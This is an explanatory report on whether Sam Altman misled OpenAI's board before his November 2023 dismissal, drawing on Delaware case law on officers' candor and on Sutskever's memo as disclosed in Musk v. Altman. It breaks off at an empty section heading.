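# The memos and testimony on Sam Altman's candor with OpenAI's 2023 board

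## Who was on OpenAI's board in 2023, and why did it say it dismissed Altman?

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Less than five days later he was back in the job, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. They had given the public no examples of what he had said or failed to say. Since then, former directors and executives have given interviews and sworn testimony, and a federal lawsuit has made internal documents public. These sources make it possible to examine whether Altman misled the board, about what, and how good the evidence is.

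### A board that answered to a mission

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task a person can, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 the founders had learned that the research would cost far more than donors were likely to give, so they set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money and capped their returns at 100 times the investment. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. Microsoft then invested billions of dollars without getting a seat on that board, as the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* explained in the week after the firing.

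Unlike an ordinary company, a nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its directors or sue them. Its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, and typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce them, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. OpenAI warned prospective investors in a 2018 term sheet, an exhibit in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), that its directors' duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit". Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of the directors could add or remove board members. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described the result as a board "answerable only to itself".

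Only the directors had both the duty and the power to check the chief executive, and those who did not work at OpenAI depended on him and his staff for much of what they knew. If he gave the board a false picture, there were no shareholders above it to notice. A complaint about candor could therefore be grounds for dismissal even if nobody had taken any money.

A simple majority of the board can no longer fire the chief executive. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of the for-profit company's nonemployee directors, according to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in 2026, Shopifreaks (2026) reported.

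### The six directors

The 2023 board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever ran the company. Brockman was OpenAI's president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was the chief scientist. The other three were the independent directors, who held no jobs at OpenAI and no equity in it. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of Quora, the question-and-answer site. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had joined the board in 2021.

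Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, led the research, product and safety teams but did not have a board seat. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, was not on the board either.

Three directors left the board earlier in 2023: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman; and Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist and longtime associate of Musk. Their departures reduced the board from nine directors to six, and the votes needed to remove Altman from five to four. Altman was not going to vote himself out, and Brockman was his close ally, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote to remove him.

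Toner testified in 2026 that the process leading to Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever got in touch to voice serious concerns about him (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The four discussed the matter privately, and Sutskever then sent the independent directors the 52-page Altman memo. It drew heavily on material from Murati and opened by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

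### Five days in November

On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. Field (2026) described the document from the trial record in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the board to act in writing without holding a formal meeting or warning the other directors, and neither Altman nor Brockman knew about the document.

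Around noon the next day, Sutskever invited Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race, to a video call and read him a short statement. Microsoft learned of the decision moments before the public did. The announcement on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2023) still gives the fullest official reason on record. It said that after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". It also said that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". The rest of the announcement covered the mission, Murati's qualifications and Brockman's removal as chair. Brockman was to keep his job, but he resigned within hours.

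The dispute since then has been over whether the facts support the board's wording. The directors said Altman was "not consistently candid," which covers omissions as well as false statements, but they did not accuse him of lying. The word "consistently" suggests a pattern, so no single incident has to be decisive. They also said his conduct had hindered their work. A critic of the board can therefore deny either that Altman was less than candid or that it affected what the directors could do.

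An internal memo of 18 November gave a milder explanation, attributing the firing to a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board" (Fortune, 2023). That wording could describe an honest misunderstanding, and it gave no hint that the chief scientist had just circulated 52 pages of accusations.

Over the weekend Murati, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, pressed for a new board and for Altman's return. The directors refused. On Sunday 19 November they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and issued a second statement, which Field quotes. They said Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" in dealing with them had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". The charge was still general, but it was now plainly about oversight and was firmer than the earlier talk of a breakdown in communication.

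By then, employees had threatened in an open letter to quit and follow Altman and Brockman to a new Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed by 20 November. Field gives more than 750 signatures "within days", which would require a larger workforce than Fortune's figure; other counts put the workforce at about 770. Murati's name came first on the letter, and Sutskever also signed, three days after reading Altman his dismissal.

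The letter counts for very little on the question of candor. The signatories objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and to the second change of chief executive in three days, and they could hardly rebut evidence they had not seen. Many also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of shares, including employees' shares, at a valuation of $86 billion, and it put the deal on hold within hours of the firing. The letter is, however, good evidence of who held power at OpenAI that week. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the episode as a case of "superstakeholders", people such as employees and key suppliers whose stake in future profits gives them the leverage that OpenAI's founders had tried to deny to shareholders.

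Altman returned on 22 November. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not initially rejoin the board. As part of the settlement, the new directors agreed to commission an independent investigation, though Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* pointed out that nothing guaranteed publication of the results. The law firm WilmerHale completed the investigation in March 2024.

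### Why there were no examples

The directors gave little detail in their statement, on legal advice. Witnesses at the 2026 trial blamed bad advice for the way the board had handled the firing, but experts quoted in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was more likely to blame.

Advice from lawyers explains the first press release better than the board's silence about its reasons over the next four days, when the company was collapsing and a few concrete facts might have saved it. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained their decision or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors still would not give their reasons, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal.

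Part of the difficulty was probably that much of the evidence came from Murati, who was now running the company. Any specific example risked exposing her, and she showed no wish to step forward. Toner complained in her testimony that Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her conversations with the directors had influenced the decision.

The directors did explain their reasons privately, at least to Murati. Early on Monday 20 November, she told Altman in a text message, which later became a trial exhibit, that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. The message does not show that the reasons were good, but it is evidence against the suspicion, common at the time, that the board had nothing specific in mind.

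Without an official account, people turned to other explanations, and one popular theory was that the firing was a dispute over speed. Fortune relayed a New York Times report that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing products to market too fast for safety. Toner denied the theory after she stepped down, and Robison (2023) quotes her as writing that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI’s work". She was a participant describing her own motives, and several of the specific complaints do involve safety. But her denial matches the board's two statements, which concern what Altman told the directors, not how fast he was moving.

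### How the evidence came out

For more than a year, the public record consisted of press reports and one former director's recollections. In March 2024, the New York Times reported that Murati had taken concerns about Altman's leadership to the board in the weeks before the firing. Isaac (2024), a reporter at the paper, announced the story on Twitter and noted that Murati had immediately posted a message about it to OpenAI's staff. In a May 2024 interview, which Fortune (2024) called her first extensive public remarks on the affair, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty but provided no documents to support the accusation.

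Hagey's book on Altman followed in 2025, with an excerpt in The Wall Street Journal. Her account drew on insiders and was much more detailed. She named specific product releases and an investment fund, and reported that Sutskever, Murati and Toner had been documenting Altman's conduct before the vote.

Sworn evidence emerged only because Musk had sued. In the autumn of 2025, his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in a recorded pretrial deposition. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the Altman memo and explained how he came to write it. Early in 2026, the court unsealed thousands of pages, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Brockman, Murati, Toner and McCauley. On 6 April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had read Sutskever's memos. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*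 (2026) summarized it the same day. Jury selection began in Oakland three weeks later. In the trial's second week, jurors watched Murati's recorded deposition and heard testimony from Toner and McCauley. Altman testified on 12 May.

Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission for profit. His claims included breach of charitable trust. Altman's dismissal became relevant to the case because Musk alleged that Microsoft had helped Altman take over the board in November 2023, and because, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported, Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility.

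That second use shaped the evidence. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", and Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) treated that remark as the key to the whole case. Musk's side had a strong incentive to draw out whatever made Altman look dishonest. Musk also runs a competing AI company and was asking the court to remove Altman from his post, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had the opposite incentive and could question the same witnesses. The jury found against Musk on 18 May because he had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether the 2023 board had been right about Altman.

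## What would count as misleading a board?

People arguing about Altman's dismissal often treat three claims as one: that he was dishonest with colleagues, that he misled the directors, and that the directors were right to dismiss him. The claims share witnesses and documents, and Musk's lawyers had little reason to separate them because they wanted jurors to distrust Altman generally. But any one of the claims could be true while the others were false. A chief executive might lie to his staff and still report accurately to his board. Directors might dismiss an honest chief executive because they thought he was bad at the job, or keep one they knew had deceived them because the company could not do without him.

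### Deceiving colleagues and deceiving directors

Suppose a chief executive tells his head of sales that the finance chief has approved a budget, when she has not. He has lied to a colleague, but he has not misled the directors, because the claim has not reached them. If he then presents the budget to the board as approved by finance, he has misled the directors too. He would mislead them in much the same way if the head of sales repeated the claim to the board in good faith and he sat in the room without correcting it. Even with a perfect record of the conversation with the head of sales, no one could tell whether either of these things happened.

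Lies to colleagues are still some evidence. An executive who misleads his deputies is probably more likely than most to mislead directors, and directors who rely on those deputies have reason to worry about what reaches them. But that inference from character is weak for any particular episode. To avoid a quarrel, an executive may tell two rivals what each wants to hear, and he may have no such motive when he reports to the board. The 2023 board's charge was about Altman's candor with the board, so confirming it requires evidence of how he dealt with directors.

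Misleading OpenAI's board is hard to distinguish from misleading its executives, because Sutskever and Brockman were both executives and directors. Anything false that Altman told Sutskever was a false statement to a director, but counting all of it as misleading the board would make the distinction useless. It makes more sense to classify each statement by its subject. Sutskever heard it as a director if it concerned something the board had to decide or oversee, and as chief scientist if it concerned the day-to-day running of the research staff. Some statements will fall in between. Telling one director also didn't amount to telling the board, since Brockman could know something for months without Toner or McCauley hearing of it.

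### Five questions to put to each episode

1. Did Altman tell the directors something, or withhold something from them?
2. Was what they heard false or incomplete?
3. Did he know that at the time?
4. Was it material, meaning important enough to matter to a director's decision?
5. Is the source a document, a first-hand witness, or second-hand evidence, meaning a witness's report of what someone else said happened?

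An episode counts as misleading the board only if Altman knowingly left the directors with a false or incomplete picture of something material. If he didn't know the picture was false or incomplete, he may still have been careless. He may also have lied about something immaterial, but that lie wouldn't have affected the directors' work. The question about sources concerns how far to believe the answers to the other questions.

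### What a chief executive owes the board

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's courts have considered at length what officers must tell directors. The usual starting point is a dispute over a small Ohio bank. In 2004 the directors of its holding company, First Niles Financial, put the company up for sale. One bidder, Cortland, offered $18 a share and said it would remove the sitting directors. William Stephens, the chairman and chief executive, agreed to send Cortland the documents it needed to examine the business, but he never did. Management told the board about the problem only after Cortland withdrew.

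In *Gantler v. Stephens*, a shareholder suit, Jacobs (2009) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that officers owe a company the same fiduciary duties of care and loyalty as directors. The court thought it reasonable to infer from the alleged facts, including Stephens's silence toward the board, that he had acted to protect his own position. But the ruling was not about silence alone, and because it came on a motion to dismiss, the court assumed that the shareholders' account was true without finding that it was.

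In a commentary, the law firm Allen Matkins objects to equating officers with directors. It argues that officers are agents of the corporation and directors are not, so an officer's duties should come from the law of agency. Agency law is also the more useful source on candor, because its rules about information are more specific. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) define an agent as someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and subject to the principal's control. A Restatement is a scholarly summary of judge-made law and isn't binding until a court adopts it.

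Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that he knows, has reason to know or should know, if he has reason to know that the principal would want them or if they are material to his duties. The principal can vary this duty by saying what it does or does not want to hear. The agent is also excused if telling the principal would violate a superior duty to someone else. So an officer does not have to report everything, and he may have a good reason to keep a confidence, but he is not excused just because the directors never asked.

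The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main court for corporate disputes, relied on section 8.11 in January 2023, in a case about the former head of human resources at McDonald's. The judge reasoned that officers must send information up to the board because directors can't supervise the company without it. A board typically meets six to ten times a year, while senior officers deal with the company continuously. He added that an officer who told a board he had no obligation to report to it would not keep the job for long.

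The duty extends to facts about the officer himself. The Delaware Court of Chancery's 2022 decision in *In re P3 Health Group* quotes an earlier ruling that a principal's decisions may depend on information about the agent's own conduct. Taken to its limit, this duty is too broad to test whether a chief executive misled the board. Directors would presumably want to know that he lies, so every lie to a colleague would become a failure to inform them. A chief executive who does not volunteer his faults may breach a duty, but the charge of misleading the directors is much stronger if he gave them an account that those faults made untrue, or if they had asked.

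Half-truths are easier to judge. The First Niles board rejected a merger offer by four votes to one without discussion, then told shareholders that it had turned the offer down after "careful deliberations". A lower court thought the phrase immaterial because the company could have left it out. The Supreme Court disagreed because shareholders who knew that the directors had a conflict of interest would have found the phrase reassuring. Jacobs held that a board that chooses to describe such events, even partly, must do so accurately and fairly. He was writing about what directors tell shareholders, but his reasoning also applies well to what a chief executive tells directors.

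### The chief executive who left out his pay talks

*City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2020, is one of the clearest examples of a material omission in the case law. Towers Watson, a consulting firm, was negotiating what the parties called a merger of equals with Willis Group, an insurance broker. John Haley, Towers' chairman and chief executive, led the talks. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Disclosure Regarding Director’s Conflict During Merger Negotiations* (2020), the Towers directors knew when they chose him to negotiate that he was in line to run the combined company, which would be twice the size of Towers, and that he would probably get a significant raise.

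According to the shareholders, the board did not know that ValueAct, an investment firm with a large stake in Willis, had given Haley a pay proposal that could have raised his compensation about fivefold. When Towers' shareholders balked at the terms of the merger, Haley went back to renegotiate on their behalf with Willis, the company that was about to become his employer. He still had not told his board about the proposal.

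The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit, reasoning in part that the board already knew Haley stood to earn more. The Supreme Court reinstated it. A board can know that its negotiator will probably gain from a deal without knowing that someone on the other side has discussed a huge increase with him. A reasonable director could have considered that discussion significant when deciding how closely to supervise Haley, or whether someone else should negotiate.

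The questions asked about Altman's conduct are unusually easy to answer for the allegations against Haley. He allegedly withheld ValueAct's pay proposal from the directors, which left them with accurate but badly incomplete information. He must have known about the proposal, because ValueAct made it to him. It was material because it bore on a decision that belonged to the board. As in the First Niles case, the court was ruling on a complaint and did not find after a trial that Haley had deceived anyone.

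The ruling also means that a chief executive accused of leaving something out cannot always rely on the common defense that the directors had the general idea or could have worked it out. They may have known that an arrangement existed without knowing the fact about it that mattered.

### Knowledge and importance

Section 8.11 covers facts that an officer "should know", but a chief executive who passes on a wrong figure because he failed to check it has not lied. Liability for damages is also narrower than the duty itself. The Delaware Court of Chancery noted in the McDonald's case that an officer is liable for failing to share information only if the failure came from gross negligence or disloyalty. Altman's honesty should be judged by what he actually knew, though failing to learn what he should have known supports a milder criticism.

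People seldom write down that they are about to mislead someone, so courts usually have to infer what they knew from their actions and the circumstances. A message to Altman that contradicts what he told the directors a day later would be strong evidence, unlike a colleague's belief that he must have known.

In the shareholder cases, an omitted fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably have considered it important in deciding how to vote. The equivalent test for a board is whether a reasonable director would probably have considered it important in making a decision or supervising a risk. It does not require proof that the directors would have acted differently. The "reasonable" standard is useful here because directors who have fired someone have a motive to exaggerate his omissions, and he has a motive to play them down.

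### Judging the source

A document from the time is generally the best evidence because it was written before anyone could adjust the account to fit later events, but what it proves depends on who wrote it. An email from Altman to the board is direct evidence of what he told the directors. A memo in which one executive repeats what another told him is second-hand evidence of any events he did not witness. Oath and cross-examination make a witness's account of what she saw and heard more reliable, but they help much less when she is repeating what somebody else told her.

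The 2023 board was not necessarily wrong to act on second-hand evidence. In April 2026, Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, rejected a dismissed chief executive's complaint that his board had relied on hearsay. He wrote that "[T]he rules of evidence do not apply in business settings" and that directors could decide for themselves whether to investigate before acting. Whether Altman misled anyone is a separate question, and a weak source is a reason for outsiders to hesitate before concluding that he did.

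### Dismissal does not require a legal wrong

The Demoulas case resembles OpenAI's in several ways. Arthur T. Demoulas profitably ran Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with 90 stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. In 2012 he told its directors that there was "only one boss in the company". A board fired him in 2014, citing, among other things, his failure to give it information. Employees walked out, customers stayed away, and he returned within months. In 2025 a new board majority, hearing rumors of another walkout, suspended him and later dismissed him.

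Laster upheld both decisions under the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Courts applying the rule do not ask whether a decision was wise. Demoulas had the burden of rebutting the presumption. He proved that he was a good operator and that the directors had not removed him over the state of the business, but the judge held that directors may consider other factors, including resistance to their oversight.

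A board can dismiss its chief executive without a breach of contract. The American Law Institute's rules let a principal revoke an agent's authority whatever the two have agreed, though the principal may owe compensation. In 2019, McDonald's directors learned of their chief executive's prohibited relationship with an employee and chose to dismiss him "without cause". Shareholders later sued the directors, partly over that choice. Sherry (2023) reported in *McDonald's board didn't ignore red flags about harassment* that the court found nothing in the complaint to support a claim that the directors had breached their duties.

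Secrecy is a harder point, since four OpenAI directors acted in writing without telling the other two. In *VGS v. Castiel* (2000), a Delaware judge held that two managers who did something similar owed advance notice to the controlling owner, who could have stopped them by replacing one of them. The state's Supreme Court affirmed the result, but Laster argued that the ruling's legal premises have no support in Delaware law. Altman had a weaker complaint than that owner because he could not replace directors on his own.

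All these cases concern businesses with shareholders or owners, so they apply to OpenAI's nonprofit only by analogy. The duty to inform carries over most easily, because an agent's obligations do not depend on whether the principal seeks a profit. The standard for what is material changes more. The Towers directors needed to know about Haley's pay because it could affect the price their shareholders got. OpenAI's directors were responsible for a mission, so a fact about safety testing, or about who controlled part of the organization, could be material to them even if it cost investors nothing.

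Courts give directors enough latitude that the board could lawfully have dismissed Altman on a mistaken suspicion, so his dismissal is not evidence that he misled it. WilmerHale later found that his conduct did not mandate removal, but that finding does not clear him of misleading the directors, because a board that has been misled can still choose to keep its chief executive.

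## What does Sutskever's memo allege?

Sutskever opened the Altman memo by alleging that Altman had a habit of lying and was "undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He did not specify there whom Altman had lied to, and his other two complaints were about the treatment of executives, whereas the directors' public statements were about how Altman had dealt with them. The memo directly supports the directors' charge only where Sutskever alleged that Altman deceived directors, and such allegations are hard to find in the passages that have become public.

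### A document the directors asked for

Sutskever explained the memo's origins in his deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. He had already told D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner what he thought of Altman, and they were concerned. He wrote the memo in reply to one of them, most likely D'Angelo, who then asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever could not remember the exact words of the request, or whether all three had made it together.

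The directors therefore knew Sutskever's conclusion before they saw his evidence. He testified that he had wanted to make them aware of Altman's conduct, but that he thought the right response was to fire Altman. In the memo, he argues for a dismissal he had been considering for at least a year, so it is unlikely to include Altman's side of each story.

At the trial on 11 May 2026, Sutskever again said that he had prepared the document at the board's request, Reuters reported. "The board" must mean the independent directors, since Altman and Brockman did not know about it. Reuters also reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering the evidence. His deposition suggests that gathering it took less time. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but the directors asked him to collect the screenshots only after they had begun talking.

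Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors because they were the only ones in the discussions. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He worried that the memo would leak, so he used a form of disappearing email, which the recipient can open for only a limited time. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what he thought would happen if it leaked, Sutskever called his worry "a generalized concern".

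The secrecy made sense if Sutskever was right about Altman, who had far more influence in the company than any of the directors. But it prevented Altman and the executives named in the memo from correcting any mistakes before the vote. An expiring message was also a poor way to send 52 pages of evidence to three directors who had to evaluate it.

### Screenshots, mostly from one person

The memo consists of screenshots and personnel documents, linked by Sutskever's text. He said he had been "pretty careful" about what he included, and that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He aimed to build a picture "from a large number of small pieces of evidence". At several points he suggested people the directors might want to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder from the research side, and he listed Peter Welinder, a product executive, as a witness. The memo was therefore partly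 a set of leads, though he later admitted that he had not followed up several of them.

Toner described the directors' reasoning in similar terms in video testimony that Fortune (2026) reported, saying they used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" and had no single cause in mind. Twenty minor incidents can be more convincing than one serious one if different people observed them separately. But most of the incidents in the Altman memo reached Sutskever through Murati. If she had misunderstood Altman, or had a grievance that colored what she passed on, many of the items would be wrong in the same direction, and adding more would not strengthen the case.

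### Is there one memo or two, and can anyone read them?

The lawyers at the deposition described the Altman memo as 52 pages long. In The New Yorker, Farrow and Marantz put Sutskever's memos at about 70 pages. The most likely explanation is that the magazine also counted the Brockman memo, which Sutskever wrote separately and also sent to the board. Farrow and Marantz referred to "memos" in the plural, and the opening they quoted from one matches the first page of the deposition document. If so, the Brockman memo is about 18 pages long, but nobody has confirmed that figure.

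Neither memo appears to have been made public in full. Lawyers labeled the Altman memo "Exhibit 19" when they handed it to Sutskever at his deposition, so the label does not mean that the judge admitted it as evidence at the trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by 3 p.m. each day. If the judge had admitted the Altman memo, all 52 pages should have been available that afternoon, but no full copy seems to have surfaced. This indirect evidence suggests that jurors learned of the memo through testimony. Sutskever confirmed to them that he had written it.

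The rule against hearsay may partly explain this. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. In the same court's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded as hearsay a Wall Street Journal article about the firing and testimony that merely quoted it. She allowed Toner's answers about an article that Toner and McCauley had written themselves, and she told the parties to handle similar disputes the same way. Much of the Altman memo repeats what Murati had told Sutskever, which would have invited the same objection, so it was much safer to ask Sutskever about his own sentences.

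People outside the case therefore have to rely on what lawyers read aloud at the deposition and what reporters have quoted. Heath (2026) reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that even the deposition is only partly public.

The choice of passages was not neutral either. Molo took Sutskever through some of the memo, but most of the questions that identify a page came from Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI. She wanted to show how little Sutskever had known first-hand, which gave her good reason to pick the items with the weakest sources. Her questions touched about ten of the 52 pages, and the rest may be better or worse sourced.

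### The fight over the Brockman memo

Much less is public about the Brockman memo. Sutskever agreed at his deposition that it was critical of Brockman, but Molo could not question him about the details because Musk's side did not have a copy. Molo said he had learned only that day that Sutskever's lawyers had one. Simona Agnolucci, a lawyer for Sutskever, replied that Musk's lawyers had known about the memo for some time and had never asked for it.

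The magistrate judge, Thomas Hixson, sided with Musk later that month. According to *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025), by the legal news service MLex, he reasoned that Musk's lawyers had no basis to know they could obtain the memo, because the public knew only that it was "self-deleting". He also thought the memo was relevant. MLex mistakenly attributed the memo to Brockman; Sutskever testified that he had drafted it.

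Sutskever still resisted, arguing that the memo was confidential and outside the agreed scope of the evidence. He offered to let Musk's lawyers review it under strict confidentiality (CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*). Hixson gave him until 5 November 2025 to hand it over. On 31 October, Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order, noting that the board had reviewed the memo before it fired Altman (MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025)).

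The order entitled Musk's lawyers to the memo but did not make it public. The directors removed Brockman as chair on the day they fired Altman, so they may well have taken Sutskever's criticisms of Brockman seriously. Those criticisms are evidence that Altman misled someone only if the memo also describes something Altman said or concealed.

### The known contents, page by page

The lawyers referred to pages by the numbers stamped on the exhibit. Page 529 is the second page, so a 52-page document would run from 528 to 579.

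On page 529, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investment and advisory firm Altman ran before becoming OpenAI's full-time chief executive, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior, including "creating chaos" and setting people against each other. Sutskever's source was Murati, who was relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, so the claim had passed through at least two people before the directors read it. If true, it would make the later complaints somewhat more believable. At the bottom of the page, Sutskever added that, as he understood it, the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, who used to work there. Murati was also his source for this claim, which has no bearing on Altman's honesty.

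On page 531, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", Sutskever alleged that Altman had misrepresented to Murati what Jason Kwon thought about safety review for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. The DSB, or deployment safety board, was an internal panel that reviewed OpenAI's models before release, and it was separate from the board of directors. All the screenshots in the section came from Murati.

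This is the most specific lie alleged in the known pages. It concerns an opinion attributed to Kwon, and anyone could have asked him whether he held it. The subject was also important. But Altman allegedly told the lie to Murati, and nothing in the public passages of the memo suggests that it reached the directors.

On pages 540 to 542, Sutskever alleges that Altman set people against each other. His examples include "Daniela versus Mira" and "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario were senior figures at OpenAI who left around the end of 2020 and helped found a rival company, Anthropic. These examples were therefore about three years old when the directors voted.

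Murati told Sutskever that Altman had pitted Daniela Amodei against her. The public testimony does not describe what Altman said to either woman, so it is unclear whether he deceived them or just handled a rivalry badly. The other example is more clearly a complaint about indecision. Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. A manager who avoids an answer may leave both sides believing he agrees with them, but the passages read out do not allege that Altman did so.

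**Jakub Pachocki (page 548).** Pachocki, a leading researcher at OpenAI, succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024. Sutskever introduced the episode by saying that Altman had lied, undermined both Murati and Sutskever, and pitted Pachocki against Sutskever. When Eddy asked what the lie was, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. She asked whether he had perceived that as lying, but his lawyer objected and the questioning moved on without an answer.

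Sutskever knew first-hand what Altman told him, which makes this item better sourced than most, but he would have had to rely on Pachocki or someone else for what Altman told Pachocki. Two conflicting statements can both be honest if the speaker changed his mind in between. The dates and wording of the conversations would help settle whether both were honest here, but the public excerpts do not include them.

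The section on pages 564 to 566 is headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" and includes a screenshot of Murati's review of Altman. Sutskever also noted that Diane Yoon, who led human resources, had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman. Retaliation against a deputy would be a serious matter for a board, partly because executives who expect punishment for criticism are less likely to bring problems to the directors. But a chief executive can retaliate without lying to anyone.

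**Page 570: texts between Altman and Brockman.** Sutskever included a screenshot of messages between Altman and Brockman. He could not remember at first how he got them, then said he thought they came from Murati. The texts could be among the best evidence in the memo because they would be in Altman's own words. Eddy asked only where they came from, and the public testimony does not include their contents or what Sutskever thought they proved.

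| Exhibit page | Allegation or item | Whom Altman allegedly deceived | Sutskever's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 529 | Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior | Nobody specified | Murati, relating what Lightcap told her |
| 529 | Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Nobody; the claim is about Brockman | Murati |
| 531 | Altman misrepresented Kwon's opinion on safety review | Murati | Murati's screenshots |
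| 541 | Altman pitted Daniela Amodei against Murati | Unclear | Murati |
| 541 | Altman would not accept or reject Dario Amodei's conditions | Nobody specified | Not stated in the public testimony |
| 548 | Altman gave conflicting accounts of how the company would be run | Sutskever, Pachocki or both | Sutskever himself, for what Altman told him |
| 564–566 | Altman subtly retaliated after Murati's feedback | Nobody specified | Murati's review of Altman |
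| 570 | Texts between Altman and Brockman | Unknown | Probably Murati |

### How much of it concerns the directors?

None of these eight items clearly concerns a statement that Altman made to the directors as a board. Only two, the safety review and the Pachocki episode, contain an identifiable statement that Sutskever presented as a lie. Murati heard the first, and Sutskever heard his part of the second mainly as chief scientist. Nothing in the public passages suggests that Altman gave D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner a false account of the research leadership, though at an AI company that is arguably the board's business.

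The count could change if more of the memo came out. Farrow and Marantz, who saw far more of it than the public has, reported that Sutskever also accused Altman of deceiving board members, so the public excerpts probably leave out the allegations closest to the board's charge. But that description would also fit a lie about office politics told to Sutskever or Brockman, who were both on the board.

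Semafor quotes Farrow and Marantz describing Sutskever's memos and Dario Amodei's notes as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They found no single piece of conclusive evidence in the papers, but some board members saw the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role.

Unlike outside readers, the directors could compare the memo with their own dealings with Altman. Toner testified that the pattern they saw included his "resistance of board oversight", which is not among the three complaints at the top of Sutskever's memo. The directors evidently had grounds of their own, and the memo may have persuaded them largely because it matched what they had already experienced. If so, the best evidence that Altman misled the board would be the directors' accounts of what he told them.

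### Dario Amodei's notes

The New Yorker also drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he was at OpenAI, where he led safety work, according to Tech Brew. He is now chief executive of Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, so he stands to gain if people distrust Altman. He took the notes before he ran a competitor, which makes them more useful than anything he might write about Altman today, although he was already in conflict with OpenAI's other leaders before he left. The notes may well support the claim that Altman misled colleagues over many years, but Amodei left almost three years before the firing, so he could not have recorded at first hand what Altman told the directors in 2023.

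## What did Sutskever confirm and concede under oath?

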